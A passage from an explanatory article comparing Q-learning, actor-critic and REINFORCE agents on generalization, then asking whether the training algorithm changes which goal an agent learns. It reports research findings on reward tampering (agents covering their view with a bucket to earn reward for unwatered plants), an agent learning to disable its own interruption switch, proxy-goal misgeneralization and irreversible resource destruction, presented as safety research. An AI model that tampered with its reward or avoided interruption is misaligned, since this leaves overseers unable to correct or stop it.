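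A bound by Li and others gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In it, the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every Q-value right is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its least-tried action. If the agent tries that action once in 1,000 steps under one exploration method and once in 100,000 under another, it may need 100 times as many steps with the second.

Exploration can also help determine what the agent learns to do. In a simplified BigFish level, swimming up takes the agent to a small fish it can eat and away from a large one that would eat it. If the agent always repeats this route, its experience doesn't distinguish swimming up from avoiding large fish, just as the corridor agent's experience didn't distinguish the coin from the wall. Encountering large fish from several directions would separate the two behaviors.

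In a full-sized game, an agent can't count its visits to every state, so EDE uses disagreement between estimates instead. Its network has five value heads, each of which predicts $N = 200$ quantiles of the return. If $\theta_{ij}$ is quantile $j$ according to head $i$, $\bar\theta_j$ the average over the $M$ heads, and $\varphi$ the weight of the bonus, the agent explores with

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\big[Q(s,a') + \varphi\,\sigma(s,a')\big], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\big)^2$$

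Suppose all the heads predict that going right earns either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The outcome is uncertain, but the heads agree on an average of 5, so $\sigma$ is zero. If half the heads predict exactly 2 for going left and the other half exactly 8, the average is also 5, but $\sigma$ is 3. Because of the bonus for disagreement, the agent goes left, where more experience would settle the disagreement. During training, 64 copies of the agent play at once with bonus weights from about 0.5 to 18, so some explore much more than others.

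The type of uncertainty used to guide exploration matters. Two agents whose exploration mixed disagreement with the natural spread of returns did worse on Procgen than an ordinary DQN. Removing either the disagreement bonus or the varied weights from EDE lowered its score, and removing the bonus lowered it more.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two rival explanations for the lag. The first was that Q-learning needs more experience to learn any given level. When they trained DQN and PPO on a single level of each game, the two did about equally well on average across the ten games where both made progress, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. The lag therefore appears only when an agent has to learn many levels together. The second was that the agent can't tell which level it is playing, but giving the Q-network the current level's number didn't improve even its training scores.

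These results make exploration a plausible cause of much of the lag, but exploration isn't the only thing that can be improved. Chen and colleagues stabilized the value estimates without adding an exploration bonus, and their agent also beat the published PPO scores.

### Does bootstrapping make networks memorize?

Lyle and colleagues place the problem in the way value-based agents learn. Bootstrapping, as they showed, corrects sharp differences between neighbouring states long before the overall level, and the loss that the agent minimizes has the same bias. Suppose the error is again divided into patterns across states. If $c_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ and $\mu_i$ the factor by which one step under the policy multiplies it on average, the squared gap between the estimates $V$ and their bootstrapped targets $TV$ is

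$$\lVert V - TV \rVert^2 = \sum_i (1-\gamma\mu_i)^2\, c_i^2$$

when the patterns are at right angles to one another, and at most this otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error that is the same in every state has a weight of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. An error that switches sign at every step has a weight of $1.99^2 = 3.96$, about 40,000 times as much. Training on observed returns would give both the same weight.

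Neural networks generalize best when similar states have similar values. According to Lyle and colleagues, bootstrapping makes a network fit sharp differences in value first, so the network learns to treat similar states separately. By the time the smoother parts of the value function appear in its training targets, it has become worse at generalizing. To demonstrate this, they trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function. The networks fitted the training states but gave poor estimates for the states in between.

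To measure this in trained agents, the researchers take a set of states and record how an update on each one changes the value of all the others:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(s_j) - V_\theta(s_j)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights after one update on state $s_i$. In a table of values, updating one state changes only that state's entry, so the matrix is diagonal and has full rank. If the network had a single weight shared by all states, all rows would be proportional and the rank would be 1. A high "update rank" therefore indicates memorization, and a low one generalization between states.

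In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents rose well above that of an untrained network, but it stayed low when there were no rewards to fit. On Procgen, the researchers measured PPO and DAAC, an actor-critic agent whose actor and critic are separate networks. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game they examined, and the actors had the lowest, though in some games the actors later overtook the critic. These agents trained on only 10 levels per game instead of the usual 200, so the results may differ in the standard test.

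If bootstrapping damages the network, a fresh network that learns from the finished agent's outputs should avoid the damage. The researchers tested this by distillation, training a new network to reproduce a trained PPO actor's action probabilities. On new Procgen levels, the copy's generalization gap was no larger than the original's, and its scores were clearly higher in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. Part of the improvement may come from the copy's fixed training targets, since an ordinary agent's targets keep changing.

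A second distillation experiment comes closer to comparing values with actions directly. Two networks learned from the stored experience of the same DQN agent, one by predicting its Q-values and the other by predicting its actions. Neither explored or used bootstrapped targets. In three of four Atari games, the network that learned actions matched or nearly matched the original agent's score. When the researchers added noise to the image, both networks were more consistent than the original agent, and the one that learned actions was the most consistent. This suggests that actions may be easier than values to learn robustly, even from the same data. But the network that learned actions also got a bonus for randomness, and the researchers tested both networks on the original games instead of new levels.

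Bootstrapping alone can't explain the Procgen results, because EDE and Chen and colleagues' agent also bootstrap. It may still hurt performance on unseen levels in a way that better exploration or more stable training can offset.

### Values depend on details that actions do not

The third explanation concerns the information a network needs. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates it with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The opening images show the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and in both levels the agent should go right. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and receives a reward of 10 for finishing each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position has a value of $0.99^{23} \times 10 = 7.94$ in the first level and $0.99^{49} \times 10 =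 6.11$ in the second.

The agent sees only part of the level at a time, so nothing relevant in the opening image shows how long the level is. The critic can correctly predict the values of both a short and a long level only by memorizing irrelevant details, such as a black background in the short level and a blue one in the long level. The background doesn't help it predict the value of a new level. If the actor shares a network with the critic, the actor's choices may also come to depend on the background.

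Level length affects advantages less than values. If a step to the left adds two steps to the agent's path, its advantage is $(0.99^2 - 1) \times 7.94 = -0.16$ in the short level and −0.12 in the long one. The values differ by 1.83 and the advantages by only 0.04.

Earlier experiments by Cobbe and others found that giving the actor and the critic separate networks, with no other change, made training much worse. The policy gradient is too noisy to train a network to interpret images, so the actor had been relying on features learned through the critic's training. In their DAAC agent, Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the actor's network to predict advantages as well as choose actions, and used a separate network for state values. IDAAC adds another network, trained to predict which of two moments in an episode came first from the actor's features at each. The actor's network is trained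 to make that prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level remains.

In BigFish, PPO scored 3.7 on new levels, DAAC 17.8 and IDAAC 18.5. DAAC had a smaller generalization gap than PPO, 2.3 against 5.5, but it also scored far higher on the training levels, 20.1 against 9.2, so less overfitting explains only part of the improvement. Across the 16 games, DAAC's average on new levels was higher than PPO's in 14, the same in Maze and lower in CaveFlyer, though most of the gains were much smaller than in BigFish.

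A Q-learning agent can't use this remedy, because it uses its value estimates to choose actions. The background does no harm if it raises or lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, since the greedy choice depends only on their order. But the network would have to separate the background's effect from the action's effect very precisely. In the short Ninja level, the background changes the value by 1.83, while the values of "right" and "left" differ by 0.16. If about 9% of the background's effect raised the estimate for "left" but not for "right", the agent would go the wrong way.

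Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning a distribution of returns reduces the problem. When the opening image could belong to either level, the network can predict both returns instead of using background details to tell the levels apart. QR-DQN outperformed DQN on Procgen, which fits this account, but better exploration brought a larger gain.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that critics memorize more when they train on more levels. They used a measure called stiffness, which compares the updates that two states would produce. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the critic's loss in state $s$,

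$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}$$

Stiffness near 1 means that an update for one state also improves the estimate for the other. In agents trained by phasic policy gradient (PPG), a successor to PPO with a separate critic, average measured stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose to 200. With a fixed number of steps, adding levels leaves less experience of each one, although the extra variety might be expected to discourage memorization.

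Moon and colleagues improved average scores across all the games, on both training levels and new ones, by deliberately making the critic less accurate. In one version, they lowered the discount in the critic's targets from 0.999 to 0.995, which cuts the weight of a reward 500 steps away from 61% to 8%. In another, they penalized large estimates. In both versions, the critic's estimates eventually leveled off below the true values.

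Delayed-critic policy gradient updates the critic less often than the actor but on more data each time. Its value estimates start below the true values and catch up during training. Its critic was stiffer than PPG's, and the agent played better on new levels. The actor and critic share one network, so separate networks aren't the only way to limit the harm that value learning does to generalization.

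A critic's forecast error can be hard for an auditor to interpret. If the critic consistently underestimates the agent's returns, the cause may be that its designers chose a shorter horizon or a delayed update, in which case the error contains no information about the agent's goal.

### What a fair comparison has to match

In many published comparisons, the agents also differ in how they choose actions during testing. PPO can sample from its action probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. All eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, nine of them without an explicit setting in the test code. EDE took the action with the highest Q-value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, while the PPO agent in the same project sampled from its action probabilities.

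Keshari then tested the same trained PPO networks both ways. The table gives average returns on new levels after 8 million training steps.

| Game | Random play | PPO, sampled actions | PPO, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, an agent with the same weights plays five times as well as chance or worse than chance, depending on the rule for choosing actions. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat a failing sequence of moves that a random step would eventually break. He also tested whether the most probable action was misleading because several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect and split the probability between them. Combining those actions still left the scores in Miner and Heist below those of random play.

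EDE's score of 0.7 in Miner is close to PPO's score without sampling, so some of PPO's lead there might come from its randomness. The set-ups and training times differ, so the numbers don't prove this, and EDE's low training score shows it had other problems in Miner. To check, a tester could let the Q-learning agent sample actions with probabilities based on its Q-values. In Heist, random play earned more than either PPO or EDE did in the earlier comparison, so ranking those two agents there gives little information about which one has learned the game.

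Several other differences can favour one agent:

- The agents should explore equally well, or the tester should try several exploration methods with each. A comparison between PPO and a Q-learning agent that explores at random may mostly measure exploration.
- Equal numbers of game steps do not mean equal amounts of learning. Q-learning agents store their experience and replay it, while PPO uses each batch for a few passes and discards it. EDE kept a million steps in storage and took about 2.5 times as long per training step as QR-DQN. In Atari games, Chen and colleagues found that four updates per game step worked better than one in some games, while eight made some results worse.
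- Replay itself has variants. Ehrenberg and others found that prioritized replay, which repeats surprising steps more often, did not help on Procgen, so EDE doesn't use it. The DQN agent of Trumpp and colleagues does.
- The networks that process the images should be the same. Trumpp's team changed a widely used network by averaging each of its final feature maps into a single number. With PPO, their largest version scored 17% higher on new levels than the original network, with 35% fewer weights. A change of this kind could be mistaken for the effect of a different learning algorithm.
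- The agents need equal effort in tuning, which is different from equal settings. With the same type of network, PPO worked best at a learning rate of 0.00035 and DQN at 0.0001, so a shared learning rate would handicap at least one of them. In the EDE comparison, the IDAAC scores came from agents tuned separately for each game, which gave IDAAC an advantage.
- Targets should reach equally far into the future. EDE's targets contain three real rewards before the bootstrapped estimate, while PPO's advantages usually draw on many more. The result for Sarsa(λ) on the small grid suggests that this can matter as much as the choice between values and a policy.

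A comparison that matched all of these would still be between Q-learning and an actor-critic method. To learn how critic-free agents perform on new levels, researchers would have to add an agent that uses the same network and the same number of steps but replaces PPO's critic with a running average of returns.

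## Does the training algorithm change which goal is learned?

Procgen scores measure how well agents play, not which goals they have learned. Researchers have argued about whether Q-learning, actor-critic methods and REINFORCE lead to different goals, but they have done less to test it. Much of the argument concerns the extreme case of an agent that is trained with reward and comes to pursue reward itself.

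### Reward as a goal

Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training does not usually produce a reward optimizer, which Turner defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. On Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button delivers the reward, but training has strengthened no computations about the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot's aims and leave more trash on the floor.

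Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. In the corridor, that means the coin and the wall.

Another objection is that, by convergence theorems, some algorithms must find the policy with the highest return if they explore enough. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a button that gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode, while the coin in cell 7 still gives 10. From cell 4 the button is worth $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$ and the coin 8.1, so a Q-learning agent that tries every action often enough will eventually learn to go to the button. Turner accepts this but argues that real agents never explore so thoroughly. An agent that never reaches cell 1 keeps collecting the coin. Turner's argument applies equally to Q-learning and REINFORCE, because neither can learn from a reward it has never received.

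Turner added a note in September 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. Turner writes that the choice of algorithm might affect whether reward becomes the agent's goal, and probably affects which other values develop. But Turner also claims that for any algorithm that computes local updates from reward, reward is a tool for updating the agent, not a statement of what the designers prefer.

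Turner's essay allows for exceptions. Training on many different tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since reward may be the only thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. Turner had not yet analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model. He also expected capable agents to care about reward to some degree, as many people seem to, but not as their main goal.

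### Predicted reward and the reward signal

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that planning agents do optimize reward. A tree search compares possible futures by the reward they would bring and picks the best. It can also find a reward the agent has never received. If a planner's model correctly predicts that the button in cell 1 pays 20, the planner goes there on its first attempt, so Turner's point about exploration does not apply to it. Turner agreed that an explicit search over rewards optimizes reward, but did not accept that AlphaZero as a whole does.

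We can resolve part of this disagreement by distinguishing an agent's prediction of reward from the reward signal, the number the environment actually sends. Suppose an agent has learned to press the button, and someone then freezes its weights and disconnects the button so that pressing it gives no reward.

- A greedy Q-learning agent still goes to the button, because its estimate is still 16.2.
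- A planner like MuZero goes there too, because its learned model still predicts a reward of 20.
- A planner like AlphaZero, which has the reward rule written into its program, goes there until someone changes the rule.

An agent that pursued the signal would go to the coin, which still gives reward. It would have to detect the disconnection, perhaps from a lamp that is lit only when the button works, and use that information when choosing. Gwern's objection therefore holds for the reward the planner predicts. Whether the planner also obtains the real reward depends on how accurate its predictions are. A planner with a very good model of where reward comes from would behave much like Turner's reward optimizer, while one with a poor model would pursue whatever the model wrongly associates with reward.

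An early set of experiments comes close to this case. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents, the deep Q-learning agent Rainbow and the actor-critic agent A2C, on small grids designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. In one grid, the agent earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, but putting a bucket over its head made all the plants look watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

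Both designs learned to take reward without doing the task when the grid was small enough to explore thoroughly, which is the exception Turner allows. But the bucket always gave reward in training, so we can't tell from this result whether the agents were pursuing the reward signal or the bucket. To find out, a tester would have to offer them a bucket that no longer gave reward.

### Can further learning correct a wrong goal?

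Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks continued learning usually corrects goals that generalize wrongly. An agent that mistakes a bad plan for a good one carries it out, receives less reward than its value function predicted, and lowers its estimate of the plan's value. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids.

How well this works depends on the algorithm. Suppose the coin has moved to cell 1, and an agent trained on the old layout walks right from cell 4, reaches the wall and earns nothing.

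- **Q-learning** had an estimate of 10 for the last step and now has a target of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to 9. Further visits lower it again and carry the lower values back along the corridor, until going left has the higher estimate.
- **Actor-critic learning** computes $\delta = 0 - 10 = -10$ for the last step, which makes that step less likely.
- **Plain REINFORCE** multiplies its update by the return. The return is 0, so the failed episode changes nothing.

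The REINFORCE agent can only learn from an episode in which it reaches the coin by chance. If it steps right with 95% probability in every cell, it reaches cell 1 before cell 7 with a probability of

$$\frac{(0.05/0.95)^3}{1 + (0.05/0.95)^3} = \frac{1}{6860}$$

Subtracting a running average of past returns helps. If the average is 8.1, the first failure has an advantage of −8.1, so the update makes the steps to the right less likely. The correction fades as the average falls towards zero. GRPO has a similar weakness when every attempt in a group fails.

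Byrnes's argument therefore applies only to agents that keep learning after deployment and whose updates compare the result with an expectation, which a value function provides. Even then, learning brings the agent's predictions into line with the reward signal, which may not match what the designers wanted. If the button in cell 1 gave a reward of 20, further learning would strengthen the agent's habit of pressing it.

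Shah and colleagues studied an agent that never stops learning, in an environment called Tree Gridworld, where it earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to leave them alone when they are scarce. At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually 10 trees. At this stage any improvement in chopping brings more reward, and the agent's experience fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible".

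Once the agent became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 parallel copies of the environment. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained. The trees recovered, and by the end six to nine were usually standing. Byrnes expects this kind of correction, but here it came only after most copies had lost all their trees.

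In other runs, no new trees could grow once none were left. The agent still cut them all down, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back. This matches Byrnes's exception for actions that can't be undone. The experiment tested one type of learning agent, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained with another algorithm would have stopped earlier.

### Q-learning and REINFORCE with a moved goal

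Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, compared Q-learning with REINFORCE. An agent had 100 moves to reach a star in a 5×5 room. It trained on 1 to 16 combinations of starting point and star position, then was tested with the star in a position not used in training. Charniak repeated each experiment 20 times.

| Training layouts | Tests solved by Q-learning | Tests solved by REINFORCE |
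|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 9% | 26% |
| 8 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 5% | 28% |

Charniak concluded that policy gradients are the better basis for research on generalization. But the two agents also chose actions differently in the test. The Q-learning agent always took the action with the highest Q-value, while the REINFORCE agent sampled from its action probabilities. In virtually every failure, the Q-learning agent was stuck in a loop, for example moving up from one cell and back down from the next. Charniak mentions in a footnote that sampling actions according to their Q-values greatly improved the results, but he left this version out because it behaved oddly in ways he couldn't explain.

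An agent moving at random would have done better than either trained agent. If it picks each of the four directions with equal probability, it needs about 56 moves on average to reach a randomly placed star in a room of this size. It must succeed within 100 moves at least 44% of the time, or its average would be higher. REINFORCE may have led mainly because its policy had kept more randomness, so its lead is poor evidence that it had learned to look for the star.

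When Charniak trained a Q-learning agent with a single star position, it still headed for that position in the test. The agent seems to have learned the goal of reaching a place instead of a star. Charniak didn't count how often this happened with each algorithm, so the study can't show whether REINFORCE agents do it less. When trained on 16 layouts, the Q-learning agents solved only 72% of them, so some of their test failures may have come from incomplete learning.

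The way the room was presented to the agent mattered more than the algorithm. Moving the star changed very little of the input, and the network had only a single layer of weights, so it was unlikely to relate the star's position to the agent's. Charniak then redrew the room with the agent always at the centre, which raised REINFORCE's success rate with eight training layouts from 24% to 93%. A network that also treated rotations and reflections of the room as equivalent solved 89% of the tests after training on a single layout. Charniak used only REINFORCE in these later experiments, so the better input might also have narrowed or closed the gap between the algorithms.

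### Rainbow and A2C with an off switch

Leike's team found a clearer difference between designs in another of their grids. The agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. The team wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions.

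Some invented returns show why. Suppose the direct route earns 43 without an interruption and −100 with one, interruptions happen half the time, and the route past the button always earns 39. A2C learns from the returns it receives, so it compares 39 with the direct route's average of −28.5 and takes the route past the button. An interruption forces the agent to move up, and Rainbow's updates attribute what happens during the interruption to that action. The Q-value for moving left, towards the goal, therefore comes only from episodes without an interruption, so Rainbow compares 39 with 43 and takes the direct route.

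Both agents had the same reward but behaved as though they were pursuing different goals. Having Q-values doesn't by itself explain the difference. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had selected. Without this change, the Q-value for moving left would have included the reward lost to interruptions.

In a third grid, two agents of the same design, both choosing actions by Q-value, learned opposite preferences because they used different update rules. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning computes its targets as if the agent will walk straight to the gold even after drinking. When the researchers replaced this update with Sarsa, which uses the Q-value of the action that the agent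 actually takes next, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. The researchers report that Rainbow also avoided the whisky when each Q-learning target counted three real rewards instead of one.

They found no such difference when they tested the agents on an unfamiliar layout. The agents had learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test moved the bridge by one cell. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out, so their failures show a lack of competence and don't reveal a goal.

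The researchers trained each agent with 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, largely because A2C was unstable. Dropping these runs makes the curves easier to read, but it could hide a difference in how often each design fails.

### Three algorithms under five changes

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared DQN, A2C and PPO on a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. After 250 episodes they changed one aspect of the task, and the agents kept learning for another 150. The table shows the success rates before and after each change, averaged over five training runs.

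| Period | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| after moving the starting area | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| after making the obstacles move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| after changing the sizes of the rewards | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| after offsetting the agent's view by one cell | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| after rounding the network's outputs | 87% | 82% | 81% |

No algorithm did best under every change. DQN coped best with moving obstacles but worst with an offset view, which hardly affected PPO. Wibowo and colleagues warn that several differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The agents also started from different levels of skill, and PPO was still improving when the changes were introduced.

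These results measure how well each agent succeeds and recovers, but they don't show which goal it learned. The target never moved and reaching it always earned the largest reward, so an agent that looked for the target could get the same score as one that had memorized its position.

### Studies of goals in a single design

Experiments that separate the goal from a proxy have mostly used one algorithm at a time. Shah's team repeated the CoinRun experiment with V-MPO, another actor-critic algorithm, and a network with memory. When they moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent usually ran past it, as the PPO agents had done. It earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was mostly touching the coin by accident. When the coin's position varied over the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The original result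 therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on a network without memory, but it comes only from actor-critic agents.

The largest study of this kind is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young. They trained 298 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target object throughout and some with a second target after the first. They put each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes.

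To test whether these choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A 200-point lead means an agent has a 76% probability of choosing the higher-scoring object. The scores were fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs and used to predict its choices in the rest. When near ties were excluded, the predictions matched the agent's preferred object 89.73% of the time. Most of these agents therefore had fairly stable preferences among objects, even though they had never had to choose between two goals during training.

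A separate model predicted an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It was right in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last target was right in 77.28% of clear cases, so earlier training had a lasting effect on the goal. Ignoring the order of the targets made little difference to accuracy, which was 87.10%.

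The agents' goals also depended on how easily the network learned each feature. With the same algorithm and network, an agent trained to find red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained to find red diamonds mainly pursued red objects. A study comparing DQN and PPO on a single object might therefore miss a difference that another object would reveal. Brown and Young leave methods such as DQN for future work. They trained one agent for each training history and recorded the agents' choices, not their critics' value estimates.

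| Study | Designs | Did the test separate goal from proxy? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charniak | Q-learning and REINFORCE | yes, by moving the star | tests solved |
| Leike and colleagues | Rainbow and A2C | in some grids | return |
| Wibowo and colleagues | DQN, A2C and PPO | no | success and recovery |
| Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld | one learning agent | yes, when trees became scarce | reward and trees left |
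| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | V-MPO | yes, by moving the coin | reward |
| Brown and Young | PPO | yes, with pairs of objects | object reached first |

The evidence here doesn't settle whether value-based, actor-critic and critic-free agents generalize to different goals. Results from the off-switch and whisky grids show that changing the update rule can change what an agent pursues in the environment where it trained. Only one study covered here scores agents by the object they reach, and it tests a single agent design.

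### An experiment that would compare the designs

Brown and Young's mazes would suit a direct comparison of training algorithms. In training, the rewarded object always has the same colour and shape. The designers intend the agent to pursue the shape, and the colour is the proxy.

1. **Use one network.** Train DQN, PPO and REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, all with the same image-processing layers, starting weights, discount and mazes. Only the output layers and the update rule differ. PPO's critic gets a separate network.
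2. **Match competence.** Save each agent when it first reaches the object in 95% of new mazes of the ordinary kind. Report how many agents never get there, because leaving them out could favour one design.
3. **Match randomness.** Let $z_a$ be the network's output for action $a$, which is a Q-value in DQN and an unnormalized score in the other two. Every agent then samples from

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

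   with $T$ set separately for each agent, so that all have the same average entropy on ordinary mazes. Check that each agent still reaches the object 95% of the time under this rule, then repeat the test with every agent taking its highest-scoring action.

4. **Separate shape from colour.** Put two objects in each test maze, one with the right shape and the wrong colour, and the other the reverse. Place them equally far from the agent and swap their positions in half of the mazes.
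5. **Score the object reached first.** Run 100 episodes per agent and count the episodes in which it reaches neither object. Add some mazes with an invisible object to estimate how often agents reach one by accident.
6. **Record the readouts.** Save DQN's Q-values and the PPO critic's estimates for every test state, along with the returns that follow. The critic may follow the shape while the actor follows the colour, much as the CoinRun critic and actor seemed to differ at the wall that the agent could walk through.

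Choosing the object requires a pilot study. If nearly all PPO agents trained on red crosses pursue crosses, another design could not do so much more often. An object that divides PPO agents about evenly would make a difference between designs easier to detect, and repeating the experiment with several objects would show whether the difference is general.

The three algorithms explore differently, so they will also collect different experience. If they end up with different goals, a follow-up could train a Q-network and a policy on the same stored experience. If the difference disappears, it probably came from exploration. The rule for choosing actions is probably the cause if the difference appears only when agents take their highest-scoring action.

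The number of agents has to suit the size of difference that the researchers want to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of agents in two designs that prefer the proxy. The number needed in each design is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. With three designs there are three pairs to compare, so a 5% overall risk of a false alarm leaves about 1.7% for each pair. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%, each design then needs 121 agents. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes 513.

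The smaller version requires training 363 agents. If each run takes 40 minutes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, training them all would take 242 hours on one graphics processor.
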